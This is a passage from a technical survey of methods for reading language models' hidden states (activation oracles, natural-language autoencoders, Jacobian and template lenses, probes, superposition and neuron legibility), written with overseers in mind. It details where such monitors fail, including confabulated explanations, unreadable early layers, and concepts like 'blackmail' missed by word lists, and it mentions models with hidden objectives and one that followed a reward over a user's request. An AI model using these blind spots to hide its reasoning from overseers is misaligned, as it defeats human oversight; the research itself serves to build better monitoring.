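In another experiment, the decoder was given knowledge that the model under study lacked. The decoder often answered from its own knowledge, and so credited the model with facts it did not know. A more capable decoder could make this problem worse, because it can draw more inferences from the same recovered words.

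### Controls for the decoder's own inferences

One control uses facts that neither the input text nor the decoder contains. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, gave each random attributes, such as a favourite food and sport, and fine-tuned models on their biographies. They then ran each model on the prompt "My name is" followed by one of the names. The oracle, trained on the original model, had to identify the person's attributes from the hidden states. For the open models, accuracy was about 5% without oracle training and 14% with it. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%.

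These results show that oracles can extract information that the text does not reveal, though not reliably. The failures may be partly due to the states themselves, since linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. The fine-tuned open models answered direct questions about the people correctly more than 80% of the time but were close to chance on yes/no versions, so they may not have stored the facts robustly.

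Injecting a known concept gives the experimenter more control. Bazzani and Mossing found directions for 58 concepts in Qwen3-8B by comparing hidden states from pairs of passages. They added each direction to the hidden states at layer 12, one-third of the way through the model, while it processed 48 unrelated documents. A judge then checked whether an autoencoder's explanations reflected the concept. A decoder that only recovered the document would be unlikely to mention the concept. The autoencoder kept improving on this test through most of its training. But in the main test, the added vector was as long as a typical hidden state at that layer, so concepts that arise naturally may be harder to detect.

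Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted hidden states to form analogies of the "king − man + woman" type, which created states that no text had produced. The explanations of these states mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

A comparison with the original text is less conclusive. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from the autoencoder's explanations than from the text. But the verbalizer is a trained language model and may have inferred the answer from recovered wording.

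Causal interventions test whether the model uses what an explanation describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The explanation of the model's state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's state. When the added change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common rhymes, although only about half of the attempts succeeded.

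The word "mouse" appeared in the edited explanation, so the intervention may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common, even though the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is good evidence that the explanation described something the model was using.

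### Confabulated details

A decoder can identify the right topic and still get the details wrong. In the rabbit example, explanations quoted text that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input against the actual text and found that claims about themes were correct more often than names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

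In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) argues that the training objective makes such errors likely. It rewards an explanation that leads to a reconstruction close to the original state, but does not penalise one that would fit a slightly different account equally well. Denamganaï tested this on an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using its reconstructor to judge which of two explanations fitted a hidden state better. The correct explanation scored better than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than versions with one altered claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%.

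This test probably makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because the reconstructor could compare each explanation with the true hidden state, which a human reader can't do. The test involved only 35 conversations and treated the verbalizer's own explanation as correct.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true, so an analyst can place more trust in them. Bazzani and Mossing substantially improved accuracy by adding a short final training stage in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they did the same throughout training, the explanations became vague. All these checks concern claims about the text. Claims about what the model was thinking matter most to an overseer, but no one can check them in the same way.

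### How decoders perform at different depths

Decoders work well over much of the network, but there is little evidence for its first quarter. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles at 25%, 50% and 75% of depth. On yes/no questions about texts, accuracy was similar at all three depths and stayed high at 33% and 66%, even though the oracles hadn't trained at those depths. It fell sharply at 0% and 10%. The researchers suggest that it fell because these layers hold less relevant information and because the oracles had never trained on them, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

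The oracle succeeded at 25% depth, whereas the Jacobian lens finds little in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before about 38%, although these results come from different models. The oracle read a single token near the end of each text, so the model must have gathered information from earlier words by that layer. But the questions were about properties such as topic or language, which the oracle might have inferred from a few recovered words.

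Similar accuracy across layers can be misleading, as the LatentQA results show. In tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy averaged 64% over layers 1 to 15 of Llama's 32 layers and was about 61% at layer 15 alone. If the model was computing the answer gradually, later layers should have been easier to read, but little change is expected if the method was recovering the input text, which even the earliest layers contain.

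The middle of the network seems to be the best place to read when the answer is not in the text. Activation oracles found secrets more reliably at 50% of depth than at 75%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders two-thirds of the way through the model, but for one model with a hidden objective they chose a layer just before the midpoint. Descriptions from an autoencoder at the later layer covered some of the model's odd behaviors but not the reason behind them. The team did not report a full comparison across layers.

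Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard autoencoder at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, but it detected concepts injected at layer 12 more reliably from the states at layers 12 and 18 than from those at layer 24. A decoder can therefore work despite some change in coordinates between layers, at least in the middle of the network. They also built a version that takes states from layers 8 to 35 together. It detected the injected concepts better but still left out roughly the first fifth of the network.

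*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a newer method that includes the earliest layers. An oracle receives the hidden states from every layer of the model, each fed into the oracle's corresponding layer. But the oracle uses all of them to produce one answer, so we cannot tell from its accuracy which layers supplied the information.

A more direct test would inject known concepts at a layer 10% of the way through the model and train a decoder on that layer. If the decoder could identify those concepts but found nothing else beyond the input, the layer would probably contain little else to find. If it could not identify even the injected concepts, its failure to find other content would be very weak evidence that the layer has none.

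## Superposition and concepts without a single word

A word list can fail even when the reader uses the right coordinates. A hidden state may hold so many features at once that they blur every word's score, or it may hold a concept that no single token names. Language decoders can describe such a concept in a phrase, but overlapping features may make a state harder for them to read too.

### How features share a vector

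A feature is a direction in the hidden state that stands for one property or concept. A state with d entries has room for only d perpendicular directions. In superposition, a model stores more than d features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so the features interfere with each other. This works as long as only a small share of the features are active at a time.

Suppose a state with two entries stores Mars, Venus and Saturn in three directions 120 degrees apart. A reader scores each planet by taking the dot product of the state with that planet's direction. If only Mars is active, with a strength of 1, it scores 1 and the other two score −0.5 each, so Mars stands out. If Mars and Venus are both active at that strength, they score 0.5 each and Saturn scores −1. If all three are active at that strength, they cancel and the state is zero.

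Much of the evidence for superposition came from polysemantic neurons, which are intermediate values inside an MLP that respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons might store one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). The first neuron then responds to both features, although they are perpendicular and don't interfere. A model might also store features nonlinearly, or build its representations without separate features.

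### How much noise the overlap creates

A simple model shows how superposition could defeat a word list. Assume that k features are active and that each adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. An active concept contributes 1 to its own score. Every other active feature contributes the dot product of two random unit vectors, which is zero on average and has a variance of 1/d. The variances of these independent contributions add up to about k/d, so the typical noise on one score is

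noise ≈ √(k/d)

For d = 4,096, the noise is 0.16 with 100 active features and 0.49 with 1,000.

A lens compares the concept's score with the scores of all the other tokens, and some of those will be high by chance. The largest of N noisy scores is about √(2 ln N) times the typical noise, or 4.8 times for 100,000 tokens. With 100 active features, the highest false score is therefore about 0.75, and a concept with a strength of 1 usually beats it. With 1,000 active features, the highest false score is about 2.4, and roughly 2,000 absent words outscore a typical active concept. (The formula runs slightly high. The true multiple is closer to 4.4, which doesn't change either conclusion.)

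This competition doesn't affect a detector for a single concept. With 1,000 active features, a detector that fires whenever the concept's score exceeds 0.5 would be right about 84% of the time. If the noise were independent at different token positions, averaging the score over four of them would raise its accuracy to about 98%. A linear probe can therefore find a concept in a layer where a lens returns noise, but only if someone has already decided to look for that concept.

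This model is idealised. Real features differ in strength, related concepts tend to have similar directions, and training may push apart features that often occur together. No one has a reliable count of k for a real hidden state.

In this model, features also add up, and a feature's strength changes only how much of it is present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a reason to doubt these assumptions. Researchers can steer a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to a hidden state. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered for a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered well for one task but steered for an unrelated one when added together. He trained these vectors to have such effects, so they don't show how often a language model's own features behave this way. He also acknowledges that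 linear probes and additive steering work well.

### Is the overlap worse in early layers?

If early layers held more active features than later ones, interference could explain why the lenses fail in early layers. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported that early layers represented many features through overlapping combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context. But this result concerns neurons, whereas a lens reads the residual stream.

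Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give a more direct, though still rough, measurement. An SAE learns a dictionary of feature directions, usually many more than d, and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₘfₘ

Here b is a constant vector, the f's are the m learned directions, and most of the weights z are zero for any one state. The average number of nonzero weights, which researchers call L0, corresponds to k in the calculation above. Training balances accurate reconstruction against a low L0. To evaluate an SAE, researchers measure how much of the variance it explains, or replace the real state with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions get.

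*DLM-Scope* (2026) trained SAEs on diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In shallow and middle layers, the SAEs reconstructed the states well with a moderate L0. Deeper layers usually needed a higher L0 for the same accuracy, and using too few features there harmed the model's predictions more. If L0 roughly tracks k, the overlap in these models gets worse with depth.

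*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a less regular pattern. Its SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, but this was harder in layers 2 to 4. As a possible explanation, the paper suggests that early layers encode simple local features and that layers 2 to 4 may be a transitional stage in which features mix more strongly. In a model with several dozen layers, such a stage would cover only part of the first third.

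An SAE can reconstruct an early layer well and still reveal little about it. For example, a dictionary with one entry per token could reconstruct the state before the first layer almost perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would only identify the current token. The usual summary scores also often fail to distinguish features that reflect computation the model learned from artefacts of the method.

These measurements are few and come from different kinds of models. They don't support the idea that superposition is generally worse in early layers, so superposition is probably not the main reason the lenses return noise throughout the first third of the network.

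### How much of the state lines up with words

Even in the middle of the network, a list of words leaves most of a hidden state undescribed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measured this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. At several layers of the workspace band, the researchers approximated each state as a sum of about 25 of the Jacobian lens's word directions with positive weights. From the share of variance this sum explained, they subtracted the share that the same number of random directions would explain. The difference never exceeded 10% of the total variance.

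Suppose, in the simple noise model, that the state had 4,096 entries and contained 25 word features of strength 1, which together made up a tenth of its variance. The rest of the state would interfere as much as 225 more of these features. The noise on each score would be about 0.25, and the highest false score would be about 1.2, slightly above the score of a typical active word. The lens works better than this in the workspace band, so probably either the rest of the state interferes with the word directions less than random features would, or the concepts in the readout are unusually strong.

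Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept in a set by recording the hidden state before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part made of up to 16 word directions and a remainder. The word-aligned part held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, but it seems to matter far more for what the model can report than its size suggests.

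The researchers then had the model think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item's representation for that of another item. Swapping only the word-aligned parts of the two vectors put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainders, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%. Swapping the lens directions themselves worked in 88%. When the researchers swapped the remainders but held the lens directions at their original values, so that later layers could not write the concept back into them, the effect fell to zero.

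A monitor that reads word directions can therefore cover much of what the model can report while missing most of what is in the state. The SAE features outside the word directions are mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping, which an overseer may not need. But an overseer can't assume that everything outside the word directions is harmless, because a model can act on a quantity that is missing from the readout, as in the line-length example in the first section.

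The word directions may also only approximate the directions the model uses. In the early part of the workspace band, the MLPs amplified the SAE features closest to the word directions even more strongly than the word directions themselves. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the lens captures the model's workspace only partially, because it can use only directions for single tokens.

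### Words that span several tokens

Many words consist of several tokens, so the Jacobian lens has no direction for them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario involving blackmail, the lens showed the act only as "black". It showed "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate tokens. A person can often work out the full word from the context, but an automated monitor that searches for "blackmail" would miss it, and one that searches for "black" would raise many false alarms. More abstract concepts may be spread over many tokens, none of which ranks highly.

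Gurnee and colleagues developed the *template lens* for longer words. They started with a list of about 12,700 common words. For each one, Claude wrote short passages in which the word would come next, without using the word in the passage itself. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged its hidden states at the last position. The word's direction at a given layer is then

t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

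where μ(w) is the average state for the word, μ is the average over the other words, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable.

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Suppose a word raises the first entry of a two-number state by 2 and the second by 1, but the first entry has a background variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. The plain difference, (2, 1), gives more weight to the noisy first entry. If the entries vary independently and λ is negligible, the formula gives (0.02, 1), which puts almost all the weight on the second. This can reduce interference from other features, as long as their activity shows up in the covariance.

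The researchers tested the template lens on 126 prompts that required an intermediate concept of one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens worked well for single-token concepts but got sharply worse as the number of tokens increased, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens's accuracy stayed roughly constant across these lengths.

The same was true of swaps, which they tried on 112 pairs of concepts. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven one changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the Jacobian lens's directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names, could not do this. For single-token concepts, the two lenses performed about equally well.

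The template lens has several weaknesses, some of which it shares with the tuned lens:

- In early layers it sometimes skips to the answer instead of showing the intermediate concept.
- Some words appear near the top of its readings on many texts to which they have no relevance. The researchers simply removed these words from the list.
- It is less reliable at the end of the network. In the final layer, the word that the model was about to write appeared among the top ten only 67% of the time.
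- Someone has to choose the words in advance, and each one takes a few hundred runs of the model.

The researchers applied the swaps only within the workspace band, so the results don't show that longer words would make the first third of the network readable.

They also built an *oracle lens*, which doesn't need a fixed list. One model learns to turn any short phrase into a template direction. A second model learns to propose phrases whose directions add up to closely approximate the hidden state. In the blackmail scenario, it produced "blackmail him by revealing" where the Jacobian lens showed only "black". For Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance after a rescaling like the one in the template formula. This lens takes much more compute because it requires fine-tuning two extra models.

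A word list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates those concepts. A longer phrase can express the relation, but the reader still has to check that the relation comes from the hidden state.

### The dispute over neurons

Some researchers now doubt that superposition was the right explanation. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern models are legible and that the field misread the original evidence. The interpretability company Goodfire published his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in October 2026.

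Part of Cammarata's case concerns a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019. The circuit seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron reads that combination. The same model was known for the illegible neurons in its last layer. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

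Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. About 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. He credits better tools and newer models for the difference.

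Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually expands into related territory. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. The estimates are preliminary, and he warns that they depend on how far one counts weak activations and on what one regards as a single job. An analyst who accepts a long enough chain of associations could describe many mixtures as one job.

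A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports stronger tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

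Random text is an easy comparison because a description that gets only the general topic right could still succeed. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations reversed 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about a Gospel whose author is John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

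Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This suggests that coordinates drift less than the rotation measurements in the third section imply, at least for these outputs.

In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the sparsity result holds beyond a single model by applying the limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three dense families (those without separate experts), by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

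In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions how selective expert neurons are. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens before they reach the neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model Goodfire used. These results show that fully explaining a prediction can require a very large number of neurons, but they are not a test of Cammarata's claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

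### Legible neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, hidden states could still be hard to read, because all the neurons add their outputs to the same residual stream and a reader of the hidden state sees only the sum. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the roughly 286,000 neurons that matter for one token write into a stream with only a few thousand entries. Many of their outputs are small or point in similar directions, so 286,000 is not an estimate of k.

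In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons of a well-trained model. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

A toy model that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons also turned out to be weak evidence that neurons compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) found that the model mixes its inputs through a noisy residual stream.

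Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as polysemantic, but they argue that the residual stream would be a problem even with a perfect set of features, because the model must write and read those features through a space with too few dimensions. As a result, two features that never occur together can appear strongly connected in the model's weights, although the connection does nothing useful. An analyst reading the weights could mistake such a connection for part of the model's computation.

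An overseer with access to the whole model could therefore read the neurons instead of the hidden state. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Models built to be legible

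Another approach is to train a model whose units are easy to interpret from the start. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, replaces ordinary MLP neurons with pairs of detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Each pair produces two outputs:

A · B and A · (1 − B)

The first is high when both properties are present, and the second is high when A is present without B. The values that attention moves between positions have the same form.

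To make the detectors decisive, training penalises values near the middle, using v(1 − v) for a detector with value v. This penalty is zero for a detector that switches between 0 and 1, but also for one that stays at 0 whatever its input. Oskin found that a strong penalty pushed detectors into this second state, and that adding another penalty for detectors that vary too little solved the problem. In the resulting model, 78% of the MLP detectors and 50% of the attention values were decisive and responded to context, and the model performed about as well as a conventional one.

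This did not make the hidden states readable as words. Oskin constrained what each unit detects but not what it writes into the residual stream. The logit lens could not read what the units wrote in the middle of the network, but a tuned lens revealed abstract content several layers earlier. Even with the tuned lens, only about half of the MLP detectors wrote something that matched a category of words. The unnamed concepts were mostly abstract, and the model spread them over many units, increasingly in deeper layers.

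Legibility also varied with depth, even under the training pressure. The share of legible values in an attention head rose from 18% in shallow layers to 78% in deep ones. Early attention may do work that can't be fully described as detecting whether a property is present. If so, neither a larger vocabulary nor cleaner units would make those layers easy to put into words.

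## What each depth computes

The remaining explanation for the unreadable early layers is that the model has not yet formed anything there that a person would want reported. If so, a better reading method would find only low-level content in the first third of the network, such as the spelling of the current word, and an overseer would lose little by ignoring it. Testing this explanation requires evidence from methods other than lenses.

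### Four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that language models process text in four overlapping stages:

- In *detokenization*, attention combines neighbouring tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of a long word or a person's first and last names.
- In *feature engineering*, the model works out properties of the things and situations in the text.
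- In *prediction ensembling*, which starts about halfway through the network, many components raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens, and their effects add up.
- In *residual sharpening*, the last few layers clear away features that the model no longer needs and adjust the final probabilities.

On the fourth-planet prompt, a model might identify Mars during feature engineering and raise the scores of "red" and other colours during prediction ensembling.

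The evidence comes from GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers attend more than later ones to the five preceding tokens, as detokenization would require. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 seems to assemble long words. When the last four tokens of a sequence formed a single word, the final token attended most strongly to the word's first token. This pattern did not appear in the comparison sequences.

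Lad and colleagues take their evidence for the feature engineering stage mostly from earlier studies, in which probes for places and dates improved steeply but smoothly over the early and middle layers. The logit lens shows little progress towards the output in those layers.

Some of the evidence for prediction ensembling comes from individual neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. A *prediction neuron* strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a *suppression neuron* strongly lowers the scores of a few. Prediction neurons appear around the model's midpoint and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. However, this calculation applies the logit lens to weights, so it would miss an early neuron that promotes a token in different coordinates,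 which later layers translate into those of the unembedding.

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that the stages describe averages over many tokens. The number of stages also depends partly on how researchers choose to describe them. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) summarises another proposal with only three stages, in which the model mixes in context, compresses it and then refines its answer.

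The stages don't match the layer ranges in Claude Sonnet 4.5 neatly. Detokenization seems to be concentrated in the first few layers, so feature engineering would begin well inside the first third, where the Jacobian lens finds almost nothing. If the proposal holds for Sonnet, part of that third should contain partly formed features.

### Removing and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues also tested how much each layer matters. They deleted one layer at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, passing its input straight to the next layer, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The damage was modest except at the ends of the network. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust.

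Swapping two layers in the middle did less harm than deleting one, and the update formula suggests why. If F₁ and F₂ are the updates of neighbouring layers, the normal order gives

h + F₁(h) + F₂(h + F₁(h))

and the swapped order gives

h + F₂(h) + F₁(h + F₂(h))

When two neighbouring layers each make only a small update to the state h, the second layer's update F₂ is nearly the same whether or not the first layer's update F₁ has already been added. Both orders therefore give roughly h + F₁(h) + F₂(h), whereas deleting a layer removes its whole contribution. The result also limits how much the coordinates can change between neighbouring layers, since each swapped layer still computed something useful from the state the other normally receives.

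The first layer is the exception. Deleting or swapping it left the models almost unable to predict the next token. Belrose and colleagues had earlier deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial; removing any other barely raised perplexity. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer works more like an extension of the embedding table. These experiments therefore set apart only the first layer, not the first third, and show no boundary near 38% of depth.

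Measuring average robustness can also miss steps that matter only occasionally. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a model can lose a layer and still get them right. Csordás and colleagues point to earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers hardly affected its performance on a test of general knowledge but did affect its performance in mathematics.

Their own measurements on Llama 3.1 70B show a change halfway up. In the first half, each layer's update is large relative to the state it modifies. The relative size drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. The direction of the updates changes at the same point. Through most of the first half, they point partly against the current state, which suggests that layers are erasing content. In the second half, they point partly along it and so strengthen what is already there. (A layer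 that erases one feature while writing another would show up only as erasing, because a new feature is roughly perpendicular to the state.)

The logit lens does badly in early layers partly because it ignores later updates, and in the first half of Llama, many of those updates seem to remove what the state already holds.

### Whether harder problems take more layers

If a model needs more layers for a harder problem, a monitor that reads at a fixed depth might catch an easy conclusion and miss a difficult one. Csordás and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none. They measured the effect e(l) of skipping layer l on the processing of later tokens, then computed the average depth of that effect:

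depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score is an average of layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer matters. If only layers 10 and 20 mattered, and layer 20 mattered three times as much, the score would be 17.5. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of steps in factual questions, but these tests used only 20 examples per level.

Curth and colleagues ran a more controlled test. Their prompts were short stories about families that ended with a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model had to complete with one word. To answer, the model had to combine 2 to 10 stated relationships. They applied the logit lens to the last token in models of up to 14 billion parameters, with 100 stories at each length.

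In every model, words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, this happened at the same layer for easy and hard stories, but these models did the task poorly, so there may have been little correct reasoning to observe. In several of the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the readings for easier stories began to improve several layers earlier.

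A causal test by Curth and colleagues supported this. They changed one relationship in a story, then copied a hidden state from the original run into the altered one. If this restored the original answer, the copied state carried the information about that relationship. By repeating this at different layers and positions, they could follow the information to the last token. Models generally used more layers to combine the information when the chain of relationships was longer. This effect was clearer in models fine-tuned on the task.

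Curth and colleagues call their evidence from models without fine-tuning limited. Still, their test suits the question better than the depth score does, because it varies difficulty precisely and uses a single answer token. The arithmetic example in Claude Opus 4.5 is also consistent with their findings, since its intermediate values appeared in the order of the calculation. A monitor that covers several layers is therefore safer than one tuned to a single layer on easy examples.

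Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers, so a hard-to-read range would probably span more layers in a deeper network.

### How a linear probe works

A probe tests directly whether a layer contains a particular property. The researcher collects hidden states from one layer, labels each with the right answer, and trains a matrix P with one row per possible answer. The probe's scores are

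z = P · h

Training adjusts P to raise the softmax probability of the correct labels. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training. To sweep a model, they repeat this at every layer and plot accuracy against depth.

Fitting a separate probe to each layer avoids basis mismatch, but someone has to choose the property and supply the labels.

High accuracy can be misleading if the probe has learned the task itself. For example, if the same words occur in training and testing, a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "river" is a noun from the word's identity alone. Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) explains. The researcher gives each word a random label and keeps it the same in training and testing. A probe can predict these labels only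 by memorising which word has which label.

A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 95% is little evidence that the layer represents parts of speech. If it scored 40% on random labels, the evidence would be much stronger.

Another safeguard is to keep the training and test sets from sharing any words, so that memorised labels don't help on the test. Neither safeguard rules out every shortcut, such as the cue "fourth" in the planet example, and neither shows that the model uses the property.

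### Middle layers compared with the last one

Simple readers trained on a model's middle layers often do better than those trained on its last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) turned the hidden states at each layer into summaries of whole texts and tested them on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts into categories or grouping similar ones. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, the older model BERT, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average absolute gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

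Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain slightly. This might matter for a 2% difference but could hardly explain one of 16%. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 review of work on several kinds of model, reports a related pattern across languages. In multilingual models, representations of different languages became more alike until about three-quarters of the way through the layers, then diverged. The last layers have to produce words in one particular language, which may explain the divergence.

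Vision models suggest that the training task determines where accuracy peaks. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy rose through to the last layer in four image transformers that don't generate images piece by piece. A fifth model, AIM, predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The final layers seem to lose some of the more general content from earlier layers when they have to prepare a narrow prediction.

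Skean and colleagues offer compression as an explanation for the strength of the middle. They take the dot products between all the token states in a text, compute the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix, and divide each by their sum to get shares p. The entropy is then

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy ranges from zero, when four tokens have identical states, to log 4, when their states are equally long and perpendicular. In Pythia, entropy dips in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model filtering out irrelevant detail.

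Outliers could produce the same dip in entropy. If one of the four perpendicular states is 100 times longer than the others, the entropy falls to about 0.003, even though the other three are as distinct as before. Massive activations could have this effect through most of the network. Skean and colleagues also found that the dip was strong in the residual stream but mild in what each sublayer adds to it, which fits this explanation. The gains on the 32 tasks hold whether or not the dip reflects compression.

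A supervised probe can also find content in the middle layers that a good lens leaves out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the output of a linear probe for verb tense in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by six standard deviations on past-tense sentences, while the word "past" stayed far down the Jacobian lens's ranking. The researchers had removed the part of the probe that lined up with the lens's word directions, so the probe used a separate representation of tense.

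For an overseer who knows what to look for, the middle layers are therefore often the best place to read. Just below 58% of Sonnet's depth, the logit lens returns fragments, but simple readers did best near that depth in other models, so how readable a layer is depends heavily on the method. These sweeps mostly compare the middle layers with the final ones, and they don't show that the earliest layers are equally informative.

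### Blending two countries

Gurnee and colleagues designed an experiment to test when Claude Sonnet 4.5 settles on one interpretation of its input. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

embedding = (1 − α) · e(B) + α · e(A)

The researchers used 16 pairs of countries whose names are single tokens, placed each pair in 40 sentences, and varied α from 0 to 1. The model receives country B at α = 0, country A at α = 1, and a blend that no real token produces at values in between. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the position of the blend at every layer.

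Their main measurement does not use the Jacobian lens. For each sentence and layer, they drew a line from the state for pure B to the state for pure A and measured how far along it the blended state lay:

share = (h(α) − h(B)) · (h(A) − h(B)) / ‖h(A) − h(B)‖²

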